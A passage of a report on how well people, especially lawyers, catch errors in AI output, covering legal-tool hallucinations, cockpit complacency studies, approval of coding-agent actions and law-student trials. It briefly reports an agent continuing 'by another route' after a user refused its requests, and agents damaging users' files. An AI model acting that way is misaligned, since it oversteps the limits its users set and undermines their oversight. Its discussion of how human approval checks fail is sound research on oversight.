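The next type of error is citing a real case that does not support the point, which the lawyer can discover only by reading the judgment. In the Stanford study, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral on a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a promise by the defendant, the company behind the online game *Second Life*, as a court ruling.

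A claim that the case contradicts is easier to catch than one it doesn't address. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven AI models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, each with a one-line claim about the decision. The models had to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The best were right up to 97% of the time, but they misclassified unaddressed claims more often than contradicted ones.

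A lawyer probably has the same difficulty, because she can stop reading once she finds a passage that contradicts the claim, but has to read to the end to be sure that nothing supports it. The 97% isn't very reassuring, because an AI model wrote the claims and three quarters of them were wrong by design, whereas most claims in a real memo are sound.

Outdated law is even harder to spot. In one early trial, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a later case that had not been overturned and that LexisNexis's own citation service marked as good law, but that case only described the old standard. A lawyer could have clicked the link, seen that mark and found the standard in the text without realizing it was outdated.

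Westlaw's tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect the software was hiding citations that carry a warning flag. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer removed the flagged citation but not the rule itself. An uncited sentence in a research answer deserves more suspicion than a cited one, although it looks like ordinary connecting text.

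Misread facts are easy to catch when the product links each one to its source, as with the renewal dates, but can be very hard to catch in a long record. For example, a memo might state the correct limitation period but count it from the wrong date, taken from somewhere in a 500-page scanned file. A reviewer could check every authority the memo cites and find nothing wrong, because the error is in the date and not the law.

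Missed authorities and missed issues are the hardest errors to see. The causes of hallucination that Magesh and colleagues identified help explain why errors are easier to see in some products than in others. Of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, 61% involved faulty reasoning, often about relevant sources that its search had found, so the right case was frequently on the screen and a careful reader could catch the mistake. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was a search that missed the most relevant sources, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinations and left the reader with the wrong cases.

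Nobody has tracked missed issues over several years as researchers have tracked invented citations, so it is unclear whether missed issues are becoming rarer. In Harvey's benchmark, an agent that overlooks one of nine planted issues fails the task, and the best model failed about 86% of tasks when Artificial Analysis first ran the test. But the published pass rates don't separate issues the agent missed from issues it found and got wrong, and a reviewer would need that breakdown more than the pass rate.

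## Why do people check less when a system is usually right?

A good legal AI product makes few errors, and many of those that remain are hard to spot. Experiments since the early 1990s suggest that people get worse at catching errors under these conditions. Psychologists ran most of the early experiments in flight simulators, because pilots supervised automated systems long before lawyers did.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

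Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

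After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. They were able to supervise the automation, but did it badly when they had other work and the automation behaved predictably. Some of the constant-reliability automation also performed poorly, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of predictability than about the effect of quality.

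Real aircraft systems fail much more rarely than this routine did. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), by Molloy and Parasuraman, therefore tested whether people would notice one failure in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks at once, another did only the monitoring, and a third watched a simple visual display. People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control, and more of them caught it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The group with the simple display also got worse over time, but the group that did only the complex monitoring caught the failure equally well early and late.

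In two studies by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, participants trusted a system more and monitored it less well as its reliability rose. The studies used more realistic levels of reliability and tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions while flying by hand and watching several simulated displays. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which also got worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays demanded more thought.

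Automated advice can mislead people even when better information is in front of them. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and participants could consult instruments that were always right. People without the aid did better at monitoring. People with it missed events that it failed to announce, and sometimes followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted. A lawyer who overlooks the sales ban in the NDA because the agent did not mark it makes the same mistake as a participant who missed an unannounced event.

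Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention. They found both problems in experts and novices alike, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. This suggests that a law firm's written reminder to verify AI output would not prevent automation bias either.

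Evidence on how much people rely on automation is more mixed. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Riley in which students could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. Only 35% used it under normal conditions, and 50% under a high workload. The share who used it did not fall after the system failed. When Riley repeated the experiments with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

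People also differ in how well they monitor automation. Gawron reports a 2001 study in which 40 students first answered a questionnaire designed to measure their potential for complacency. Those with high scores did worse at monitoring the automation and at steering by hand. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) recommends designing for the individual operator when a system is almost always right. A firm that tests its review process on its most careful associate may therefore learn little about how well its other lawyers check.

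### Four reasons why detection falls

People check less when their attention moves to other work. Gawron cites an analysis of 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992, in which failure to monitor was the major problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task, and over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent reason. One of the examples is the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami in December 1972, when the crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice they were losing height. A lawyer who answers emails while she reviews a mark-up has the same problem, and a record of how long the document was open would not show it.

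People become less vigilant when they spend a long time watching for something that seldom happens. This probably explains the decline among people who watched the simple display in the 1996 study, since they had no other task to distract them. Legal work seems most exposed to this problem in a supervision queue of standard NDAs. Reading a single unfamiliar contract is more like the complex monitoring task, on which performance held up.

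People trust a system more as it keeps getting things right. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes the evidence on the link between trust and attention as scarce, although earlier work by the same researchers suggested that people look less at automation they trust more. Trust based on a good record is reasonable, but people may need a longer record than they think. An associate might stop opening the contracts after finding forty contract summaries accurate. If 2% of the summaries were wrong, she would have a 45% chance of seeing forty correct ones in a row, and if 5% were wrong, a 13% chance. These figures assume that she would notice every error in the summaries she checked.

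When a system is usually right, people also seem to miss a larger share of its errors because those errors are rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. In visual search experiments, participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and report whether it is there. When few images contain a target, participants miss a larger share of the targets. They tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, applies this effect to AI and argues that highly accurate output can take more effort to verify because its few errors are easier to overlook.

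People check less partly for good reason. Suppose an odd phrase in a contract summary is four times as likely to appear in a faulty summary as in a sound one. If 20% of summaries are faulty, a summary with such a phrase has a 50% chance of being wrong, and most lawyers would open the contract. If 2% are faulty, the chance is about 7.5%, and a busy lawyer may let it go. She is just as attentive in the second case, but she dismisses the phrase more often because she reasonably judges that an error is less likely.

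These causes overlap in practice, and most studies cannot show how much each contributes. This matters when choosing a remedy, because an uninterrupted hour may help a distracted lawyer, but it will not change how rare the errors are.

### Is it wrong to check less?

It is often sensible to check a more reliable system less. A pilot who watched a nearly perfect gauge as closely as a faulty one would be neglecting the rest of the aircraft. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray raised this objection to the early research, arguing that missing a failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who divides her attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it happens. To show complacency, a researcher has to know how often a person should have checked and show that she checked less often than that.

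The objection has some force against the 1993 experiment. Participants also had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel, so looking away from the automated routine was part of doing the job well. But the people who watched the simple display in 1996 had no other task, and they still got worse. It is also hard to see why a sensible person would keep using a system after it had plainly failed, as a third of Riley's pilots did.

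This report defines complacency as checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, which allows for the objection that a reliable system needs less checking. The break-even rule for review is one way to apply this definition. If a review costs $50 and catches 70% of errors, and each missed error loses $5,000, the review prevents an average loss of $700 when 20% of outputs are wrong. When 2% are wrong, it prevents $70, which only just justifies the cost. If the lawyer's attention drifts at that error rate and she catches only 40% of errors in the same ten minutes, her review prevents $40 but still costs $50, which is worse than no review.

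Suppose instead that she deliberately spends five minutes on each output and catches 40% of the errors. She spends $25 to prevent $40 in losses, a net gain of $15, compared with $20 for the careful review. With other work waiting, the shorter review is a reasonable choice. An observer could not tell from her detection rate alone whether she chose a lighter review or drifted into a worse one. If a missed error could cost $200,000, like the sales ban, cutting the review to save $25 would be complacent. She can make this choice well only if she knows the error rate for her kind of work and bears the loss herself, which is often not the case.

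*Flow-by-Flow* cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that supervisors need more compensation to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose a careful check takes an associate effort that she values at $10, and her firm pays her a bonus for each error she finds. If she always finds the error, the bonus must be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile when 20% of memos contain one, and at least $500 when 2% do. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even a well-motivated supervisor can review only so much.

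### When weaker checking still gives better results

The number of errors that get past review depends on volume as well as on the error rate and the detection rate. For N documents,

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − d).

Suppose a firm replaces an older product with a far more accurate one and its lawyers become less careful. The figures are invented:

| Product and reviewers | Documents (N) | Error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | Errors made | Errors that get through |
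|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older product, careful review | 1,000 | 20% | 70% | 200 | 60 |
| Newer product, weaker review | 1,000 | 2% | 40% | 20 | 12 |
| Newer product, weaker review | 10,000 | 2% | 40% | 200 | 120 |
| Newer product, careful review | 10,000 | 2% | 70% | 200 | 60 |

At 1,000 documents, the newer product is much safer, although its reviewers catch a far smaller share of its errors. Even if nobody checked its work, only 20 errors would get through, compared with 60 before. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't prove that a better product has made clients less safe. But the decline still lets more errors through, because lawyers who kept catching 70% would miss only 6 instead of 12.

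The result reverses if the firm uses the time it saves to handle ten times as many documents. The newer product then lets through 120 errors, and reviewers would have to catch 70% of errors again to bring the number back down to 60. Each client's document is still safer than before, with 1.2 errors per 100 documents instead of 6, but the firm, its insurer and the courts deal with twice as many errors in total. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the same point about a public agency that receives more applications because of AI.

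A smaller improvement in accuracy leaves much less room for weaker review. If the newer product made errors in 10% of documents instead of 2%, its reviewers would have to catch at least 40% of those errors to match the old result at the same volume. If they caught only 30%, they would miss 70 errors instead of 60.

Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. Suppose the older product's 60 missed errors were wrong dates that cost the firm's clients $1,000 each, and the newer product's 12 were missing authorities that cost them $10,000 each. Clients would lose $60,000 with the older product and $120,000 with the newer one. The newer product's errors could easily be the more expensive kind, because vendors find omissions harder to prevent than invented citations.

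Average accuracy doesn't show how much human review a product needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed human review of 39.2% of its work to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed review of only 29.6% to reach the same target. Two legal research tools with almost the same benchmark score could differ in the same way.

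### Recruiters with better and worse AI advice

Some researchers claim that better AI can even make the final decision worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model of why this could happen and an experiment with professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good. Before any advice, she thinks the chance is p. An AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a measures how precise the AI is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the candidate is good becomes

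P = s^(a−1) × p / [s^(a−1) × p + (1 − s)^(a−1) × (1 − p)].

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. She can examine the candidate herself, which in the model always gives the right answer but takes effort that reduces her payoff by C. She therefore examines the candidate only when P lies between C and 1 − C, and otherwise follows the AI.

Suppose p is 0.5, C is 0.1 and the AI scores a candidate at 0.7. If a is 3, P is about 0.84, so the recruiter is not sure enough to follow the AI. She examines the candidate and is certain to decide correctly. If the AI improves and a is 4, P is about 0.93, so she follows the AI and is wrong about 7% of the time. Her payoff net of effort rises from 0.90 to 0.93, but the employer, who cares only about the decision, is worse off. The problem disappears if the AI is useless, because she examines everyone, or if it is perfect, because she doesn't need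 to examine anyone.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. They judged candidates only on mathematical ability, and he could score their judgements because the candidate data came from an international survey that had tested maths skills. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. On average, recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on the résumés than those with the good AI and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. He reports that they were also more accurate. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

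This finding is much less secure than its fame suggests. In *Human-AI collaboration*, the blogger Collins (2024) calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 74.4% with the better AI and 75.4% with the weaker one, a difference of one percentage point between the two AI groups. According to Collins, the weaker AI's advantage is clearer on a measure that also uses the recruiters' confidence, but it is only just statistically significant. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

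Collins also points out that the good AI was right 85% of the time on its own. Recruiters who always accepted its advice would have scored about 85%, so those who scored 74.4% must have departed from it in at least one decision in ten, and mostly wrongly. They may have looked less carefully, but their wrong corrections lowered their accuracy more than their inattention did.

Recruiters also read that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that these words affected people more than the accuracy figures did. If so, the effort a lawyer puts into review may depend partly on how the vendor describes the product, and phrases such as "client-ready" could lead lawyers to check less.

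Résumés are also a poor source of evidence about mathematical ability, so the recruiters had little to help them improve on the AI. A lawyer reviewing a contract summary can check it against the contract, and if she does, her corrections should be right far more often than the recruiters' were.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Software developers have spent more than a year approving AI agents' work many times a day. A coding agent may ask for permission before it runs a command, edits a file or connects to another computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

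Neither figure alone measures carelessness. If almost every command is safe, approving 97% of them is correct, and a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. A plan appears once, includes an explanation and leaves room for a different opinion. This modestly supports showing lawyers a plan before an agent starts.

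In a direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

The decline is consistent with the cockpit experiments, but the size of the failure may not carry over to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would have had no consequences for them. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and a tester whose task is to write code may not think of security as part of the job. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an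 automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is very low, and it would have to be several times higher in a more serious setting for approval to be a strong safeguard.

Many developers stop reading permission requests. Anthropic says that 62% of users have at some time switched off permission checks or chosen not to see further requests for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let an AI agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this rose to over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. It also reports that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced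 users in about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving each step, which may be a better use of their attention. This works only if they are watching, and stepping in cannot undo an action that takes effect at once.

Growing trust is not the only explanation for these habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Refusing is less attractive when it takes time and may change nothing.

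Sometimes even an alert reviewer could not have caught the error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without approval, and in 31, the approval request gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. A legal reviewer can face the same problem with a queue entry that reads "standard NDA, two minor changes". The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they do not show how often approval fails.

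Reviewers can feel confident and still miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants were confident while missing defects that produced no visible sign. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. A lawyer who skims a tidy memo and confirms that every link opens has made the same kind of general check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) found that people who reviewed a long record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. An improved display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

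### What carries over to legal review

A lawyer reviewing a contract should have an advantage over a pilot, because the contract does not change while she works. She can stop when she is tired, read a clause twice, or close her email and make review her only task. The 1993 participants did well when they had only one task. If these experiments are a fair guide, a product's consistent reliability should do little to weaken a lawyer's checking when she gives the contract her full attention.

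But a lawyer who can set her own pace can also rush. Every participant in the simulator had the same 30 minutes, while a lawyer with a full queue decides how long to spend on each item and gets no signal when she has spent too little. Her other work competes for her time even though it isn't on the same screen. At the 45 seconds per request that Flank's example implies, she has no time to make review her main task.

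Lawyers can often correct an error later, since a partner may notice it before a brief goes out, and even a filed brief can sometimes be amended. A missed error in legal work is therefore less serious on average than a missed engine failure. But the partner's review helps less if she relaxes because an associate has already checked. If the two independently catch 40% of errors each, together they catch 64%. If the partner trusts the associate's review and catches only 10% of the errors the associate missed, together they catch 46%. Later correction also depends on someone noticing the error, which is unlikely with the sales ban.

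When the automated routine failed, the simulators also displayed the malfunction, so a participant who looked at the right display could detect it. Similarly, a reviewer can find the sales ban by reading the sentence on the page. A missing authority doesn't appear on the page, so the experiments are a better guide to contract review than to open legal research.

Lawyers have longer to become less careful than the participants did. Bailey and Scerbo saw monitoring decline over a few sessions, while a lawyer may use the same product every day for a year. Pilots also train for rare failures in simulators, whereas a lawyer who misses an error may learn of it months later or never.

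## Do people, and lawyers in particular, catch the errors of generative AI?

Participants in the cockpit experiments supervised software that raised an alarm or stayed silent. Generative AI returns a finished answer with reasons, so anyone checking it has to work out at least part of the answer themselves. The best measurements of how often people do this come from short reasoning puzzles. Trials with law students have mostly measured the quality of the finished work and the time it took.

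### Accepting wrong answers to short puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 people. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions before collecting the data. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

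Participants with AI access had a ChatGPT assistant inside the questionnaire and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the obvious wrong answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the correct answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave the assistant's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good answers from bad ones. People with access to the assistant were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), and those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

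The 80% figure covers only the questions on which a participant opened the chat, so it is not the share of all AI errors that people miss. Participants were probably most likely to open the chat when they could not solve the puzzle alone. People without the assistant got only 45.8% of the answers right, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. Comparing the two groups measures the harm better. When the assistant was wrong, people with access to it got 31.5% right, about 14 points less than people without it. Bad advice therefore made them lose nearly a third of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

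The assistant's correct answers helped participants more than its wrong answers hurt them. When the assistant was right, participants with access to it answered 71.0% of questions correctly. Across all questions, they averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the assistant was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way whatever its error rate, the assistant would raise their scores as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 64% of the questions. People who check badly can still do better with AI than without it, as in the earlier example of the firm that switched to a more accurate product.

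### Time limits, rewards and feedback

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, they answered 32.6% of questions correctly, against 46.9% for people with unlimited time. The limit hardly changed how often people accepted a wrong answer after consulting the assistant (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without it), but it did seem to make those who rejected a wrong answer less likely to find the right one. Across all three experiments combined, people under time pressure corrected 6.2% of the assistant's wrong answers and rejected another 13.8% but still got the question wrong. A lawyer with 45 seconds for each entry in a supervision queue may likewise suspect an error without having time to identify it.

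In the third experiment, 450 people answered questions online. Some of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without these rewards and feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were relying on the assistant more appropriately and were not simply more suspicious of it.

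| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Wrong AI answers rejected after consulting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

Scores without AI also rose, which makes the improvement less impressive. Wrong advice left people with rewards and feedback about 19 points below their score without AI, and people with neither about 12 points below. The comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without AI in this experiment, but it suggests that participants with rewards and feedback tried harder on every question and were still about as vulnerable to wrong advice.

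The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. This matters for lawyers because the risk of sanctions is a far stronger incentive than 20 cents, but they rarely learn within seconds that they accepted a bad answer, and with a contract they may never learn it. If feedback caused most of the improvement, professional pressure alone may fall far short of doubling the share of errors that lawyers reject.

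Shaw and Nave's results are weak evidence about systems that are usually right, because they designed their assistant to be wrong about half the time. The cockpit experiments suggest that people would check a more reliable assistant even less. But the wrong answers in this study were the ones people are most tempted to give themselves, so they were unusually hard to notice. Participants who received no feedback also had no easy way to learn that the assistant was unreliable, and probably treated it much as they treat ChatGPT in ordinary use. Participants who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often.

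The study is stronger evidence that people don't always check answers, even when checking is easy. One addition is enough to test the answer that the ball costs 10 cents, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Few legal errors are that easy to test. The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. In the third experiment, they were about as confident after consulting an assistant that was wrong as after consulting one that was right.

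### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Experts may do better because they can check the advice against their own knowledge. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the software's suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Expertise helped a lot, but wrong advice still roughly halved the experts' accuracy. The software suggested a category and did not write text, so the result may not carry over directly to generative AI. But like contract reviewers, the radiologists had the evidence they needed in front of them the whole time.

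### Law students with three generations of AI

Researchers at the University of Minnesota have led three randomised trials of AI in legal work. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor there, worked on all of them.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had law students do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The researchers timed the students and graded the work without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the least skilled students gained the most.

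The second trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), tested newer tools. Upper-level law students worked with Vincent AI, a research product that retrieves legal sources; o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering; or no AI. The participants were 127 students at Minnesota and the University of Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%.

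In this trial, students who used Vincent AI did not introduce more hallucinations into their work. Schwarcz and colleagues do not claim the same for o1-preview, which had no legal database to draw on but deepened the students' analysis.

The result for Vincent AI is encouraging, but it measures only residual error, e × (1 − d), so it doesn't show whether Vincent AI invented very little (a low e) or the students removed most of what it invented (a high d). If the tool rarely invented anything, a law firm might need only a light check for hallucinations. But if the students caught most of them, a firm that dropped this checking would get much worse results than the trial did.

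### The 2026 trial: better first drafts

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026), by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz, reports the third trial. The trial tested whether students who use AI early in a project understand the law less well afterwards. About 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota each completed four tasks, according to the abstract as reproduced in Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI* (2026).

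Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's post that quotes the paper at length, describes the tasks. The students first had 75 minutes to write a memo summarising the law from five sources. The subject, restrictions that bind the later owners of personal property such as goods, was unfamiliar to them. They then had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without any materials. After that, they had 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the law to a client's problem, and 20 minutes to revise it.

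Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first memo. All of them took the quiz and wrote the second memo without AI, and used it for the revision. In the American Arbitration Association podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explained that students in the AI group had to upload the sources, ask Gemini to summarize the rule, then read the sources themselves and check the summary against them.

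Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better. The time saving was much smaller, about 12% on the figures given in a discussion at Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026). One of the researchers said there that students without AI took 69 of their 75 minutes on average. A critic put the AI group's average at 61 minutes, and the researcher did not dispute it. A small time saving is plausible because the AI group had instructions to read all the sources anyway.

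The AI group did better on the second memo, which students wrote without AI, although the researchers had predicted it would do worse. Schwarcz's explanation is that AI helped these students understand the law. The advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's first memo.

The AI group may have done better on the second memo only because it had better notes, since students could consult their first memo while writing the second. The abstract reports a gain only for the second memo. For the quiz, which students took without notes, it reports that AI use did not reduce comprehension. These results fit better notes at least as well as better understanding. The difference matters to a law firm when an associate has to answer a judge's question without her notes.

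The critic at Leiter Reports objected that the students without AI had too little time to absorb the sources. The researcher replied that the packet was only 12 pages and that the team had tested the time limit beforehand, but admitted that nobody knew how students divided the time between reading and writing. Missing data also limits what the trial shows about review. The AI group was told to check Gemini's summary, but the published accounts don't say how many errors it contained or how many the students corrected.

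### The 2026 trial: worse revisions

When students revised their memos with Gemini in the last stage, weak memos improved and strong ones tended to get worse. Midwest Frontier AI says the decline was modest in many cases, and that the revisions moved everyone closer to the average without changing the overall ranking.

This is the closest the Minnesota trials come to showing that law students miss AI errors. It is surprising because the students were reviewing changes to their own memos, which they had finished minutes earlier. Schwarcz suspects that Gemini made small wording changes that blurred or repeated a precise point, and that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted them. He adds that writers easily overlook ambiguity in their own work because they already know what they meant. For example, an edit from "must" to "should" in a memo reads smoothly but weakens an obligation. Schwarcz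 makes clear that this explanation is speculation.

Part of the decline may also be statistical. Grading is somewhat unpredictable, so some memos get a high mark partly by luck and would tend to get a lower one if graded again, even unchanged. Weak memos would tend to rise for the same reason. The trial cannot show how large this effect was because every student revised with AI, so there was no comparison group that revised without it.

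A better model might not have produced the same decline. Schwarcz says that AI also hurt some strong students in earlier work with GPT-4, but helped strong and weak students alike in the trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview. That trial, however, did not end with tired students revising finished memos. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that he advises limiting AI use under tight deadlines and when tired, which is when many lawyers would most like to use it.

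None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether students who use AI every day lose the ability to judge its work. Schwarcz considers this the biggest risk and bans AI for his first-year students because of it, though he says there are no data on it yet for law. In medicine, Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies, which linked regular use of AI to worse results when the doctors worked without it. A lawyer who lost skill this way would find it hardest to notice what the AI had left out.

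### Distrust of AI documents

Lawyers often say that they distrust AI, and in one experiment they gave lower ratings to documents labelled as AI-generated. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, recruited 75 lawyers and law students, mainly through a Czech university. Each rated two acknowledgements of debt, one-page documents in which a debtor confirms what he owes. People had written both, but one was labelled as AI-generated and the other as human-written. The researchers swapped the labels for half of the participants.

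The same documents scored 4.69 out of 5 for correctness with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Thirty-five participants rated the "human" document as more correct, 7 rated the "AI" one as more correct, and 33 rated them equally. Lawyers seemed less influenced by the label than students. Among lawyers, 14 rated the "human" document higher and 5 the "AI" one, compared with 21 and 2 among students. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and only 33 lawyers took part.

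The AI label made participants judge the documents more harshly, but the study cannot show whether harsher readers catch more errors, because the documents had no serious errors to catch. Both met the requirements of the Czech Civil Code, and every comment about legal requirements was positive. The criticisms included redundant wording and missing detail. If harsher readers only find more to dislike, the client pays for extra editing that does not make the document safer.

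The task also encouraged criticism, because participants were told to score a document of 200 to 250 words. Shaw and Nave's participants needed an answer and had an assistant offering one. A busy lawyer who is given a finished AI mark-up is probably somewhere between the two. She may have a low opinion of AI in general and still accept a particular paragraph it wrote.

### Fake citations and the habit of checking

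In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they check AI citations against a reliable source. Students who had come across fake citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that students start to check after AI has misled them.

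It is at least as likely that checking citations leads students to discover fake ones as that discovering fake ones leads them to check. A student who never checks can use dozens of fake citations and truthfully report that she has never seen one. John and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment cannot establish whether the checking or the discovery came first. If checking leads to discovery, the 80 students who reported no fake citations may include some of those who had used the most.

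The survey also relies on what students say they do. Shaw and Nave, and the Minnesota researchers, observed what people did, and Harasta and colleagues collected real judgements, though of documents without errors. Law students know they are expected to check AI output, and 82% of the sample knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court. Even so, 53% said they checked only "sometimes". The share who check regularly could well be lower than the survey implies. The students were volunteers who were easy to reach, so the percentages don't describe Indian law students as a whole.

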